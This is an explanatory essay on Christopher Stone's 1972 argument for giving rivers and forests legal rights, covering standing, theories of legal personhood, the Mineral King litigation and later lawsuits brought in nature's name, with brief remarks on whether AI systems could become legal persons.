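# Christopher Stone's argument that every extension of rights once seemed unthinkable: its record with rivers and forests, and what it predicts for AI

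## Standing, legal rights and legal persons

In 1972 Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed that American law give rights to forests, oceans and rivers. He knew this would sound odd, and argued in his article *Should Trees Have Standing?* that every earlier extension of rights had also seemed "a bit unthinkable" until it happened. Legislatures and courts have since made several rivers legal persons, including New Zealand's Whanganui, and lawyers now debate whether AI systems could become legal persons too. Does the rivers' history give any reason to expect that they will?

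"Rights for a river" can mean that somebody may go to court about the river, that a judge must count harm to the river as well as harm to people, or that the river is a legal person, as a company is. A legal system can grant one of these without the others.

### Who may sue over a polluted stream

Standing is the entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. Suppose a factory empties its waste into a stream, and a man named Jones owns land on the bank lower down. Under the common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England, Jones has a property right to water fit for household or at least farm use, and he can sue the factory for fouling it. A hiker who loves the stream cannot sue, and nobody can sue on the stream's behalf. When Stone (2010) returned to this example in the third edition of *Should Trees Have Standing?*, he stressed that the right is Jones's,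 that any damages go to him, and that if he wins an injunction (a court order to stop), he can sell it back to the factory at a price that suits him, regardless of the effect on the fish. The suit may well protect the stream, but only as a side effect of protecting Jones's interests.

So the stream's protection depends on whether the landowners sue, and Stone gave several reasons why they might not. They may be polluting the water themselves. They may depend on the polluter for their living. In 1895 a California court refused the attorney general an order against a lumber mill because the owners downstream, most of whom depended on the mill's business, had not complained. Or each owner's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. If a factory does $10,000 worth of harm a year to 100 landowners, each of them loses about $100. To recover that, a landowner would have to prove his specific loss,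 show that the factory's use of the water was unreasonable, and show that it had some practicable way to stop. Most people wouldn't sue, so no court would consider the full $10,000 of harm.

A court that denies standing finds only that this plaintiff may not raise the matter, not that the defendant behaved lawfully. Standing also depends on the claim, not just the person, so Jones can sue over his own stream but has no standing over a stream in the next valley, where he owns nothing.

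### What it takes to hold a right

Stone remarked that lawyers had no agreed usage for the term "legal right", and he began with a minimum requirement that some public authority be prepared to review actions that appear to infringe the right. If a university expels a student and no judge or official at any level can make it give reasons or hold a hearing, the student has no legal right to his education, however good his moral case.

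Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, starts from the work of the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who noticed that people use the word "right" for different legal relations. Jane has a "right" to look at her neighbour's garden from her window, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence. Her right is only a liberty, which means she is permitted to look. A claim-right is stronger, because somebody else owes a matching duty. When Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right to payment.

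Legal philosophers disagree about why Ali has this right. On the will theory, he has it because he controls Maria's duty and can demand the money or let her off. On the interest theory, he has it because her duty serves his interests. Ali has the right on either theory, but a baby can neither demand nor waive anything and so has no rights on the will theory. On the interest theory, the baby has rights, but so does a dog that a cruelty statute protects. Neither theory extends easily to a river. A river makes no choices, and philosophers dispute whether anything can be good or bad for the river itself, as opposed to the people and animals that use it.

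### The usual account of a legal person

Outside the law, "person" mostly means a human being, or a being with a certain kind of mind. Lawyers have long used the word in a sense that requires neither. Gray (1909), in *The Nature and Sources of the Law*, gave the standard definition of a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties" (quoted in Liebman (2026), *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Gray explained that someone with only rights or only duties would be a person too. His contemporary John Salmond likewise applied the word to any being that the law regards as capable of rights *or* duties. On the usual account, then, a legal person is anything that the law treats as capable of either.

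Courts have sometimes required a legal person to be capable of bearing duties as well as holding rights. In 2014 a New York court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. Newborn babies cannot bear them either, and Liebman points out that courts that reason this way still treat babies as persons, which makes the argument hard to sustain.

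An infant is a legal person from birth, even though she cannot sign a contract or answer for a crime and understands neither. Legal personhood therefore does not require understanding one's rights.

A corporation is stranger, since it has no body and no experiences. In 1809 Chief Justice John Marshall called it an "invisible, intangible and artificial being" in a case about whether anyone could bring a suit in its name. Stone traces the puzzle to medieval lawyers, who had to explain how a kingdom or the Church could hold obligations. A king could bind himself to a treaty on his honour, but the lawyers needed something to hold the obligation after he died. A modern company meets the same need on a smaller scale, since it still owns the factory and owes the debts when its shareholders and directors change.

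Ships are the oddest of the standard examples. In an 1844 case, as Stone recounts it, pirates had seized a brig named the *Malek Adhel* and used it without the owners' knowledge. The United States condemned the ship and sold it. The owners objected that they had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court replied that their innocence did not matter, because the case was against the vessel for an offence the vessel had committed. Treating the brig as the offender allowed the government to take it however innocent its owners were, and did not require anyone to believe that the ship had meant any harm.

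On this account, a legal person does not have to be human or conscious. Consciousness is not enough either, since judges in New York, Connecticut and Colorado have declined to recognise elephants as persons, though few people doubt that elephants feel. The philosopher Richard Tur, whom Liebman quotes, called personhood an "empty slot" that anything capable of rights or duties can fill. Proof that an AI system is conscious would therefore not by itself make it a legal person, and a lack of consciousness would not rule it out.

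### Kurki's bundle

Visa Kurki, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, thinks this definition is too simple for the cases it has to cover. He calls it the Orthodox View, and his main objection is that it clashes with what lawyers believe about rights. Nearly everyone, including almost every court, agrees that babies are legal persons and that animals are not. But if the will theory is correct, babies have no rights, and since they also bear no duties, the definition implies that they are not persons. If the interest theory is correct, animals have rights, so the definition implies that they are persons.

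Some lawyers, especially in continental Europe, avoid part of this difficulty by defining a legal person as anything with the *capacity* for rights, whether or not it has any yet. Kurki answers with an imaginary woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts, but whom anybody may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for many rights, but it would be odd to say that the law treated her as a person.

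His alternative, the Bundle Theory, models personhood on ownership. Lawyers commonly explain ownership as a collection of separate entitlements, such as using a thing, selling it and keeping others away from it, and an owner can lose one of them and remain an owner. Legal personhood on Kurki's view is a collection of the same sort, and he names its elements "incidents". Some are passive, so that even a baby can have them:

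- strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity;
- the capacity to own property and to benefit from contracts and similar arrangements;
- immunity from being anyone's property;
- standing, the status of a victim in criminal law, and the capacity to suffer harms that a court will recognise.

The active incidents are the power to manage one's own legal affairs, for instance by making a contract without a representative, and liability for one's crimes and civil wrongs. They require some understanding of what one is doing. A normal adult has both the active and passive incidents, while a baby has only the passive ones. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood.

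The gain is clearest in historical cases that don't fit the yes-or-no answer Gray's definition requires. American law before the Civil War treated enslaved people as property, yet punished them for crimes. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal statute against stealing mail, and said that a slave was both a person and property. Liebman observes that enslaved people had the burdens of personhood and none of its benefits. The medieval outlaw, by contrast, was stripped of rights but could not be owned, and so was neither a person nor a thing on Kurki's scheme. Married women acquired the incidents of personhood one after another over many years, so any date chosen for when they became persons would be artificial.

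The Bundle Theory has weaknesses, some of which Kurki concedes. Its boundaries are vague, and it gives judges no threshold for how many incidents make a legal person. Raffael Fasel has proposed a simpler solution, which keeps the old definition but counts only fundamental rights. Johan Hermansson argues that any cluster concept of legal personhood is untenable. These are serious objections to the theory as a definition, but it is still useful as a checklist, because one can ask which incidents a river or a machine has received without first settling how many make a person.

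The checklist is useful because lawmakers word these laws differently. Gordon (2018), in *Environmental Personhood*, notes that Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature without naming it a legal person, while New Zealand's statutes confer legal personality on a particular forest and a particular river. All of them are persons by Gray's definition, which adds little more. With Kurki's approach, one looks at what each text provides: who can sue, over what harm, and whether anybody can still own the land or the water.

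Legal persons do not all have the same rights. Stone pointed out that American corporations cannot claim the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and the Supreme Court gave fifteen-year-olds procedural protections in juvenile courts without giving them the vote. A being can also have rights without standing. A cruelty statute may give an animal rights, in the interest theorist's sense, that only a prosecutor can enforce.

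### Acting for someone who cannot act

A baby who cannot speak can still have standing because a guardian can sue for her. A guardian is a person or body with legal authority to act for something that cannot act for itself. In Kurki's example, someone injures an infant named Mari. A guardian brings the suit in Mari's name, the court looks at the injury to Mari, and the compensation is hers. A mother who sues over her own distress at her child's injury is in the same position as Jones beside his stream, and the child benefits only incidentally, if at all.

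When an old man becomes too confused to run his affairs, people concerned for him can show this to a court, which then appoints a guardian to manage them. Courts similarly appoint a trustee to oversee a bankrupt company's business and speak for it. In 1972 Stone proposed extending this familiar arrangement to forests and rivers. He answered the objection that a stream cannot talk by pointing out that corporations, states and universities cannot talk either, and that lawyers speak for them.

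The reply answers the objection about speech, but it leaves out a difference between lawyers and guardians. A company's lawyer takes instructions from its directors. Mari gives no instructions, so her guardian has to judge what would be good for her, and can do so because people know roughly what is good for babies. A river's guardian has less to base that judgment on. If a dam turns a fast river into a calm lake full of different fish, for example, it is unclear whether the dam has injured the river or only changed it.

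Kurki takes this as a reason to doubt that a river can be a legal person at all. He holds that a legal person must be an entity for which things can go well or badly, which covers sentient beings, organised groups and perhaps, one day, AI systems. He argues that there must be some limit, since nobody could say what it would mean to confer personhood on a single sip of coffee. He accepts that a statute naming a river as a person is valid law but denies that it settles the philosophical question, because scholars may still conclude that something other than the river really holds the rights. He also grants that the answer may differ for people whose traditions regard the river as a living being.

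David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, writing about AI, argue instead that a legal authority's decision is enough to make something a legal person. Kurki has the better argument about what a legal person is, if only because of the coffee example. The disagreement matters much less in practice. A guardian with a statutory power to sue for a river can stop a polluter under either theory, and a river whose statute provides no workable guardian gains little from being called a person.

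## Stone's 1972 argument and three ways to read it

Stone proposed rights for nature before he had an argument for them. In the 2010 edition, he recalled teaching an introductory property law class how societies had changed their minds about what people could own and who could own it. Near the end of the hour, with his students losing interest, he asked them what a radically different legal outlook would be like, and answered that nature would have rights. The class was in uproar. Afterwards, he asked himself how a tree could have rights and had no idea. He wrote the article to restore his credibility by showing that the idea, whatever else might be wrong with it, "was not incoherent".

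### The opening argument

Stone began with Darwin's *Descent of Man*. Darwin thought people at first cared only for themselves and a few others close to them, and that their sympathies then spread to their neighbours, to people of all races, to the disabled and finally to animals. The history of law, Stone wrote, "suggests a parallel development". He supposed that in the earliest societies no one outside the family had rights, and neither did some people inside it. A Roman father could kill his children, sell them, or marry them off as he chose. Since then the law had made persons of children and, if imperfectly, of prisoners, aliens, women, the insane, Black people, foetuses and American Indians. It had also given rights to nonhuman things, including corporations, trusts, cities, ships and nation-states.

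He argued that before each of these changes, the new holder of rights had seemed "a bit unthinkable". In his view, people mistake a thing's lack of rights for a fact of nature, when it is a convention that suits those who already have rights, so they never ask whether to change it. In his explanation, people resist giving a thing rights until they can see it and value it for itself, but they find it hard to value it for itself until they have given it rights. He called this "something of a seamless web". He then proposed, "quite seriously", giving rights to the natural environment as a whole.

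### Testing the history

Stone's claim is about how people greeted each proposal, so the evidence should be proposals and the reactions to them, and he had some good examples. In 1858 a Virginia court considered the will of a slave-owner who had let his slaves choose between freedom and public sale. The court held the provision void because a slave was a thing and could not choose, and said that giving property legal capacity would be "a legal solecism and absurdity". In 1875 the Wisconsin Supreme Court told a woman who wanted to practise law that nature had made women for the home, and that choosing such a career was "treason" against the natural order. Her counsel had argued that "person" in the statute on who could practise included women. The court joked that if "person" always included women, the state could prosecute them for fathering illegitimate children. In 1884 Oliver Wendell Holmes,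 then a judge in Massachusetts, seems to have found it inconceivable that anybody could owe a legal duty to someone not yet born. By 1972 courts widely accepted suits over the negligent killing of a foetus.

In these cases, judges called a proposed extension of rights absurd or unnatural, and the law later accepted it. But someone in each case had already found the idea thinkable. The slave-owner had written it into his will, and the woman in Wisconsin had hired a lawyer to argue for it. The rulings show what particular judges thought, but they are little evidence of what legislators or the public thought.

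Some of Stone's other quotations are weaker evidence. In *Dred Scott*, the Supreme Court's ruling that Black people could not be American citizens, the judges described them as "a subordinate and inferior class of beings". That shows a court treating an exclusion as natural, which is part of Stone's point, but it does not show how people received later proposals to end it. *People v. Hall*, an 1854 case in which California's highest court stopped Chinese witnesses from testifying against white men, fits his argument even less well. Stone notes in a footnote that the statute barred Black people, people of mixed race and Indians from testifying, and did not mention the Chinese. The judges read them into it. The court had therefore widened an exclusion, while Stone's argument needed an extension of rights that people thought unthinkable. For the medieval view that Jews were like wild animals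 protected by a forest law, he relied on a history book from 1904.

For several groups on the list, including prisoners and American Indians, Stone quoted nobody who said that giving them rights was absurd. On Roman children he followed the Victorian legal historian Henry Maine, but noted that another scholar, Edvard Westermarck, doubted whether fathers still had such arbitrary power even in early Roman law.

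Stone's non-human examples are uneven evidence too. As late as 1819 John Marshall was still remarking that a corporation existed "only in contemplation of law", but he was puzzled about what a corporation was, which is different from thinking it absurd to give one rights. The Fourteenth Amendment provides better evidence of resistance. People had generally taken it to protect freed slaves, but the Supreme Court treated a railroad company as a "person" under it in 1886, and Justice Hugo Black was still objecting in 1938 that corporations "have neither race nor color". The *Malek Adhel* case concerned blame, and the ruling let no one sue for the brig's benefit. There is no evidence that rights for trusts, joint ventures or municipalities ever surprised anyone. One listed right-holder, a kind of partnership under Subchapter R of the tax code, no longer existed when Stone wrote, because Congress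 had repealed the provision effective 1969.

The foetus raises a different problem, because the law was moving in both directions. Stone conceded in a footnote that more liberal abortion laws could be a step "back in the direction of rightlessness for the foetus", or one towards greater rights for women. He cited Hohfeld's point that one party's right is always another party's lack of one. In 1970 the California Supreme Court had refused to count a foetus as a "human being" under the state's murder statute. Then, as the article was going to press, a New York judge appointed a law professor as guardian of a foetus whose mother, a stranger to the professor, was about to have an abortion. It is hard to say which of these decisions fits a history in which rights only ever expand.

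Judges have dismissed as absurd some extensions of rights that the law later adopted. Stone's claim about "each successive extension" is broader, and his list includes only extensions that happened.

### Three criteria and a polluted stream

Most of the article explains how rights for nature would work and hardly depends on the history. Stone held that a thing must meet three criteria to have legal rights: it can sue at its own behest, the court must weigh injury to it, and relief must benefit it.

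He illustrated them with two societies that both permit slavery. In one, when somebody beats a slave, the master may sue for the fall in the slave's market value and keep the money. In the other, the slave sues for himself and keeps damages based on his own pain and suffering. Both societies give people some reason not to beat slaves, and in both the man remains a slave. But he holds rights only in the second, where he can bring his own case for his own injury and receive the damages. Stone thought that American law treated streams like the slave whose master sues.

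An 1886 case shows how one court weighed injury. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to stop a coal company from discharging foul mine water into a tributary of the Lackawanna River. The judges said the landowner's trouble was a "mere personal inconvenience" that had to yield to a great public industry. They compared the landowner's interest with the company's and did not consider the fish.

The amount of damages and who receives them also matter. Suppose a polluter does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, including the harm to the stream itself, but the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000 between them. A court that compensates only the landowners charges the polluter $3,000. If stopping would cost $5,000 a year, the polluter saves money by continuing to pollute. If the court charged the full $10,000, the polluter would save money by stopping. So whenever stopping costs between $3,000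 and $10,000, the outcome depends on whether the court counts the stream's own damage. And since the $3,000 goes to the landowners, none of it has to be spent on repairing the stream.

Stone first suggested that courts measure harm to a stream by the cost of repairing it, such as dredging it, cleaning the water and restocking the fish. He admitted that this standard could be too demanding. In his example, a nuclear power station by the sea saves a million homes a dollar a year each, but warms the water enough to threaten a rare species of sea urchin, and preventing the warming would use up the whole million dollars. He suggested that the operator might instead establish a colony of sea urchins elsewhere. Where no repair was possible, courts would have to estimate the harm, as they already do for human pain and suffering. He thought they should err on the high side, because people kept discovering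 that they had done more damage than they realised.

Stone acknowledged that such figures would be "implicit normative judgments" about what society ought to value. That makes it less clear what weighing an injury to the stream means. A judge who puts a price on the loss of some sea urchins is at least partly deciding how much people should care about them.

Stone did not want these rights to be absolute. He dismissed as silly the idea that nobody would be allowed to cut down a tree, and pointed out that human beings have rights and states could still execute them. Most of what he wanted was procedural, like the expelled student's hearing. The National Environmental Policy Act, for example, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project and the alternatives to it before going ahead. Stone called the Act "a splendid example" of making rights through procedure,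 and wanted similar duties for private companies. He would have gone further only for a short list of natural objects, such as the Grand Canyon, which would get the strictest review.

### Who would speak for the forest

Stone proposed that a "friend" of a natural object who thought it was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian. He expected groups such as the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund to come forward. If a mining company threatened a large tract of land, the guardian could inspect the land, sue in its name and speak for it when officials set pollution standards. Any damages would go into a trust fund, which would pay for repairs and the guardian's fees.

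He also thought that guardians would spare the courts from hearing the same case repeatedly. If a group called the Committee to Preserve our Trees loses its case, the same people can reorganise under another name and sue again. If a guardian sued for the trees, the judgment would bind the trees no matter who later sued on their behalf.

Stone answered the objection that nobody can know what a forest needs by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water by the dry blades and the yellowing. He was surer of that than the attorney general could be that "the United States" wanted to appeal against a judgment. The reply works for a dry lawn or for pine trees in smog, but these are easy cases because the plants are obviously sick and everybody agrees on the cure. In a footnote he allowed that the difficulty grows with the size of the thing. It is easier to say that the pines want the smog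 to stop than to say that the mountain cares whether the pines survive.

Deciding what counts as one natural object is also hard. Stone imagined a guardian suing on behalf of a stream and losing, then another guardian suing the same polluters on behalf of the whole river, and perhaps a third on behalf of the entire water cycle. He believed courts could sort this out, as they do in class actions.

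A second objection was that public officials already protect nature. The Department of the Interior looks after federal land, and state attorneys general can sue polluters. Stone answered that the department had no authority over private land and had to serve many interests besides conservation, and that attorneys general had limited powers and too many other problems. This was a reasonable answer in 1972, but it is hard to reconcile with his plan for supervising the guardians. Because a forest has no human beneficiaries to watch its guardian, he suggested borrowing from the law of charities and giving that job to the attorney general, the same official he thought too busy to protect the forest.

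### Defence, explanation or prediction

Readers can take the opening history in at least three ways. The defensive reading is that seeming absurd is little evidence against a proposal. The explanatory reading is that people cannot see a thing's worth until it has rights. The predictive reading is that the next unthinkable extension of rights will probably come, as earlier ones did. Stone did not distinguish these readings, and each has some support in the text.

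The defensive reading fits best with the rest of the article. Stone wrote that each new proposal is "bound to sound odd or frightening or laughable". If he is right, good and bad proposals sound alike at first, so people can't tell them apart by whether they seem laughable. The argument doesn't need every item on his list, because a few clear mistakes, such as the Virginia and Wisconsin rulings, are enough to show that people can be confident a proposal is absurd and be wrong. If some extensions, such as trusts, never struck anyone as odd, then oddness may still be weak evidence against a proposal.

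Stone did not treat the history as a sufficient reason for giving nature rights. When colleagues asked what they would gain by giving up some of their own interests for nature's, he considered asking whether they would say the same about Black people or women, but decided that such retorts were "no more responsive than the question itself". He argued instead from human advantage, warning about warming oceans, flooded coastal cities and damage to the part of the atmosphere that blocks dangerous radiation. He treated an even stranger idea the same way, suggesting that Alaska's wildlife should perhaps count when the country divides up seats in Congress. He said that there was "nothing unthinkable" about this and that there might be a good case for it. The defensive reading goes no further than that, and leaves open whether the case is good.

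The explanatory reading also has plenty of support. Stone asked readers to imagine two societies with identical legal rules, where only one society says that rivers have rights. He thought their laws would come to differ, because judges would read vague rules, such as those on who has to prove what, more generously in the society that talked of a river's rights. He also believed the Supreme Court's rulings against school segregation had made Americans aware of moral needs that they could not deny once they saw them.

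Even so, Stone hedged by writing that proposals to extend rights sound odd "partly" because people see a thing without rights as something for their own use. Burdon, in *The Rights of Nature*, leaves out the "partly" and adds that this was as true of slaves, women and children as it is of nature. Without the "partly", the claim can't be right, because if nobody could value a thing for itself until it had rights, nobody would propose giving it any, except perhaps by accident.

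Some of Stone's own evidence also suggests that concern can come before rights. In 1966 a New Jersey court said that a wildlife preserve resisting a pipeline needed less proof than an ordinary landowner would, though it did not treat the wildlife as having rights. In November 1971 the Senate voted 86 to 0 for a bill that aimed to end the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. Stone could answer that the senators wanted clean water for people. But he also cited a scholar who claimed that the Chinese had stripped their forests despite a tradition that taught the unity of man and nature, and he admitted he could not say how a change in popular attitudes would lead to reform. The modest version of the explanation, that rights help people take a thing seriously, is plausible, but his examples do not establish more than that.

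The predictive reading has the least support. Stone did write that American law was "already on the verge" of giving some rights to nature, but he based that forecast on a few years of American environmental law. In 1965 a federal appeals court had let conservation groups challenge a hydroelectric project on the Hudson River although they claimed no economic loss, and other courts had followed. The older history he cited, including the example of Roman fathers, added no support to the forecast.

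Stone came closest to a general prediction in a footnote about a mouse. Prisoners in Suffolk County, New York, had tamed the mouse and named him Morris. A jailer flushed Morris down the toilet, and the prisoners sued. The judge rejected the case and quoted Robert Burns's poem "To a Mouse". Stone wondered what purpose such jokes served, and suggested that people joked about women's liberation because they uneasily sensed that the protests were justified and that recognising them was "inevitable". They may have, but people also joke about ideas that are never accepted, and Stone offered no way to tell the two kinds of joke apart. On the article's last page, he wrote that he could not say how far off legal rights for nature were.

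The premise that supports the defence also undermines the prediction. If every proposal sounds absurd at first, sounding absurd is no evidence that one will succeed or fail.

### The first reactions, and Stone's view in 2010

Soon after Justice William O. Douglas endorsed Stone's article in a Supreme Court dissent, a practising lawyer named John Naff mocked the idea with a poem in the *American Bar Association Journal*. In the poem, mountains turn litigious, porpoises seek release from custody, and "Our brooks will babble in the courts, / Seeking damages for torts." It ends with Naff promising to sue his neighbour's tree for dropping leaves on him. In 1983 a Michigan appeals court wrote an opinion entirely in rhyme to uphold the dismissal of a suit over a tree hit by a car, although the plaintiff was the tree's owner rather than the tree itself. Stone complained of a reluctance to argue with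 him "prose to prose", and one reviewer decided that he was a communist. By Stone's own account, however, most reactions to the book version were favourable, so not everyone found the proposal laughable.

Burdon takes Naff's choice of comic verse as a sign that lawyers were not ready to consider the idea seriously. That is probably fair, but Naff also used the verse to argue that nature's lawsuits would swamp the courts. Stone replied in 2010 that lawyers value their time too highly to donate it to a brook with a hopeless case, and that legislators could limit who may act as guardian. He had already made a serious proposal similar to Naff's joke about suing the neighbour's tree. In his 1972 article, he suggested that nature might have liabilities as well as rights, so that a river's trust fund could pay for the crops that its floods destroy.

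The philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Burdon quotes, also found rights for rocks and rivers "comical", but he gave a reason. He argued that a landslide that uproots a pine forest does not violate the trees' rights, because rights are a human invention and do not apply to what one part of nature does to another. The defensive reading does not address this argument, since it responds only to ridicule. Burdon accepts the point and limits nature's rights to its relations with people. That preserves Stone's main proposal, in which the polluter is human, but not his suggestion about floods, because Burdon thinks it is nonsense to say that nature has duties.

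More than 35 years later, Stone judged that the article had won a lasting place in environmental law and ethics, "quite out of proportion to its actual impact on the courts". He found that nature had made little headway on the first of his three criteria, suing in its own name. There had been few such cases, and the lawyers who brought them nearly always added a person or an organisation as a second plaintiff in case the court rejected the first. He blamed this, with some irony, on the success of the environmental movement. Once judges had made it easier for people to sue over damage to nature, lawyers had less need to name a river as a plaintiff.

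Stone was more satisfied with the other two criteria. Payments into funds for environmental repair had become common, although the Justice Department objected that penalties belonged in the public treasury. Courts had also begun to count damage to nature beyond its market price. The Interior Department had proposed that polluters pay the lesser of the cost of restoration and the value of the lost use. Under that rule, a dead fur seal would have cost a polluter about $15, the price of its pelt. A court rejected the rule because Congress had preferred the cost of restoration. These are gains for seals and rivers, but the 1972 test required all three criteria, so a river that benefits from a fund but cannot sue still does not hold rights.

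Stone had become less confident about what a river needs. He described a Florida power company that returned river water a little warmer than it had taken it. Water plants and the manatees that ate them flourished, while other species declined. He no longer thought anyone could learn from the river whether its guardian should sue, a question his lawn example had made look easy. "Humans prefer, not rivers," he wrote, and concluded that the law would have to choose what state of the river to protect without reference to the river's own interests. This gives up part of his original idea, which was that rights would make a river count for its own sake.

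Stone still thought it mattered who the plaintiff was. In one case, a zoo visitor saw an orangutan named Rusty, who lived alone in a cage and did not once raise his eyes. To get into court, she had to plead that the sight had spoiled her own enjoyment of the animals. Stone wished somebody would sue for the orangutan, "even if they would lose."

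## The Mineral King case and later lawsuits in nature's name

The Supreme Court was the first court to consider Stone's proposal, as he had hoped. After the property class, he wrote down his three criteria and asked the law library for a pending case in which they might change the outcome. The library found one within half an hour. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Walt Disney's company from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and an appeals court had held that the Club lacked standing. Stone thought the Club's own injury was doubtful but the valley's was not. If the valley were the plaintiff, a court could go on to decide whether the resort was lawful.

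### Why the Club did not mention its members

The Forest Service approved Disney's plan for a $35 million resort in January 1969. The resort would take 14,000 visitors a day on national forest land that Congress had also made a game refuge. A new road and power line would cross Sequoia National Park. The Sierra Club sued that June, arguing, among other things, that the permits covered more land than Congress allowed and that officials had not held proper hearings.

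The Club could have said that its members camped in the valley, but it didn't. *The Trees Are Still Standing*, McKeown's history based on the justices' papers and on interviews, attributes this to the Club's effort to win an injunction halting the project during the case. The Club had to show that the harm an injunction would prevent outweighed the harm it would cause Disney. Its lawyers feared that injury to the members would not be enough but thought that damage to the valley would be, so they pleaded only the latter. A district judge granted the injunction, but the appeals court reversed him in 1970 because no member claimed to be affected except by disliking the project.

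### How the article reached Justice Douglas

Stone learned of the case in October 1971, too late to get an article to the lawyers before they argued it. But Justice William O. Douglas, a lifelong campaigner for wilderness, had agreed to write the preface to a special issue of the *Southern California Law Review* on law and technology, and the editors were due to send him the drafts in December. Stone wrote the article at what he called an almost breakneck pace, and the editors squeezed it into the issue, though he admitted it did not belong there.

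Douglas seems to have learned of the idea even sooner. According to McKeown, he wrote the first draft of his dissent in about two hours on 17 November, the day the lawyers argued the case, and it already used Stone's examples of ships and corporations. The law review mailed him a summary of the article that day, too late to have been his source. Richard Jacobson, one of Douglas's clerks and a friend and protégé of Stone's, later said, "I am the culprit." McKeown thinks Jacobson probably passed on an earlier summary. Douglas's secretary then asked the editors to send Stone's draft right away.

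McKeown found no sign that anyone asked whether it was proper to send one justice an argument about a pending case outside the rules for briefs. Douglas had sat on the board of the plaintiff, the Sierra Club, in 1961 and 1962, and he gave up his life membership only in December 1970, a month after the Club had asked the Court to hear its case. Stone had aimed the article at the justice most likely to agree with it, so Douglas's support is poor evidence of how judges in general would receive the idea.

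### The ruling and the dissent

The Sierra Club lost *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) in the U.S. Supreme Court by four votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, even when many people shared it. But the plaintiff had to be among the injured, and the Club had not said that its members used Mineral King. Other conservation groups told the Court that the Club ran regular camping trips there, but the Club's own pleadings did not mention the trips. If a long-standing interest in nature were enough to sue, Stewart saw no objective basis for turning away any other sincere group, however small or new, or any individual who cared as much.

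The Club had argued that it could lose either way. If it claimed no harm to its members, it would lack standing to sue, and if it did claim such harm, a judge might refuse the injunction because a private injury counted for less than the public's interest in the resort. Stewart replied that a plaintiff who has standing because of his own injury, such as a camper whose holiday in the valley would be spoiled, may then argue for the public's interest in the whole valley as well.

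Douglas wanted a federal rule that would let people bring such cases in the name of the threatened valley, river or grove. He said the case should be called *Mineral King v. Morton*. The government's lawyer had warned that letting the Club sue would hand too many government decisions to judges. Douglas answered that the agencies in charge of such places often fell under the influence of the industries they regulated, and he accused the Forest Service of siding with lumber companies. He argued that somebody should be able to speak for the valley before the bulldozers came, but he did not claim that it should win.

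Douglas's proposal covered only part of Stone's. He did not discuss how a court should measure the valley's injury or who should receive any damages. Stone expected judges to appoint groups such as the Sierra Club as guardians. Douglas compared his rule to the appointment of a guardian, but he thought the people who hiked, fished, hunted or camped in a place should speak for it. He said people "merely" caught up in environmental news might be treated differently. Yet under Stewart's rule, those same hikers and campers could already sue in their own names. The two justices therefore disagreed less than their language suggests about places with regular visitors, since a visitor could bring the case under either rule, in the place's name under Douglas's or in their own under Stewart's.

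No other justice adopted Douglas's rule. Justice Harry Blackmun, who also dissented, called it imaginative but would have let the Club sue either on its record as a conservation group or on condition that it rewrite its complaint. He pointed out that people living near Mineral King were unlikely to object to the resort, because they would expect to make money from it. Stone had noticed the same problem with landowners who depended on a polluting mill.

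### What happened to the valley

Blackmun feared that Disney would build quickly and that its opponents would give up, but neither happened. Stewart had noted that the Club could ask to amend its complaint, and it did so, pleading harm to its members and adding a claim under the National Environmental Policy Act. The district judge let the case go on. The project stalled while the government prepared an environmental assessment of almost 600 pages, Disney lost interest, and in 1977 the parties agreed to dismiss the lawsuit. Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park the following year, and nobody ever built the resort. The valley was protected without having to be a plaintiff, and without a final ruling on whether the permits were lawful.

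Other environmental groups learned to find a member who used the place and to say so. Two lawsuits over the Navy's use of sonar, which can harm whales, show how much this mattered. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued on behalf of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, with no human plaintiff, and the court held that the animals had no standing. In *NRDC v. Winter*, conservation groups brought essentially the same challenge in their own names and those of a few members, and got standing. They filed statements from nineteen people, including a diver who enjoyed meeting sea creatures and someone who walked on the beach once or twice a week and complained of seeing whale spouts less often than before. Standing got them into court, but in 2008 the Supreme Court sided with the Navy over the injunction.

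Stone called it "grotesque" to treat a suit against killing whales as a suit about somebody's lost view of them. He may be right, but a lawyer who wants to protect whales will still sue on behalf of a plaintiff judges accept.

### A river, a bird and some turtles

Lawyers brought suits in nature's name in the years after the article. Stone lists eight early examples, but some are weaker than they look. A lawsuit for the town common in Billerica, Massachusetts, was only threatened, because the government changed its road plans before anyone filed it. A tree on the list was not a plaintiff. Some California landowners had asked a court to make their neighbours trim pines that blocked an ocean view, and the neighbours argued that the pines had a right to exist untrimmed. The judge rejected this argument and quoted Stone's own remark that rights for the environment need not include every right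 one can imagine.

The Byram River was a plaintiff in a suit to stop pollution from a sewage plant run by Port Chester, a village in New York. The complaint also named a person affected by the pollution, so the court never had to decide whether the river could sue. The village settled the case in 1976 and promised to run and monitor the plant in a way that protected the environment.

The palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, won its case in 1979. A federal court found that Hawaii was endangering the bird by letting wild sheep and goats damage its habitat, and ordered the state to remove them. But conservation groups had sued alongside the palila, and the result did not depend on the bird's being a plaintiff. Later in the dispute, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, remarked that the palila was a plaintiff in its own right. When the whales' lawyer relied on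 that remark in *Cetacean Community*, the same court dismissed it as "nonbinding dicta", meaning a comment that had not affected the earlier ruling.

The strongest precedent for animals is a Florida lawsuit over sea turtles, which sought to keep vehicles off their nesting beaches and to control artificial lighting. The defendants objected that the human plaintiffs had motives of their own, but the court said the case could proceed regardless because the turtles were plaintiffs too. It also allowed another species of turtle to join. Stone reads this as a real grant of standing to the turtles, but he concedes that later courts could discount it because the case also had human plaintiffs.

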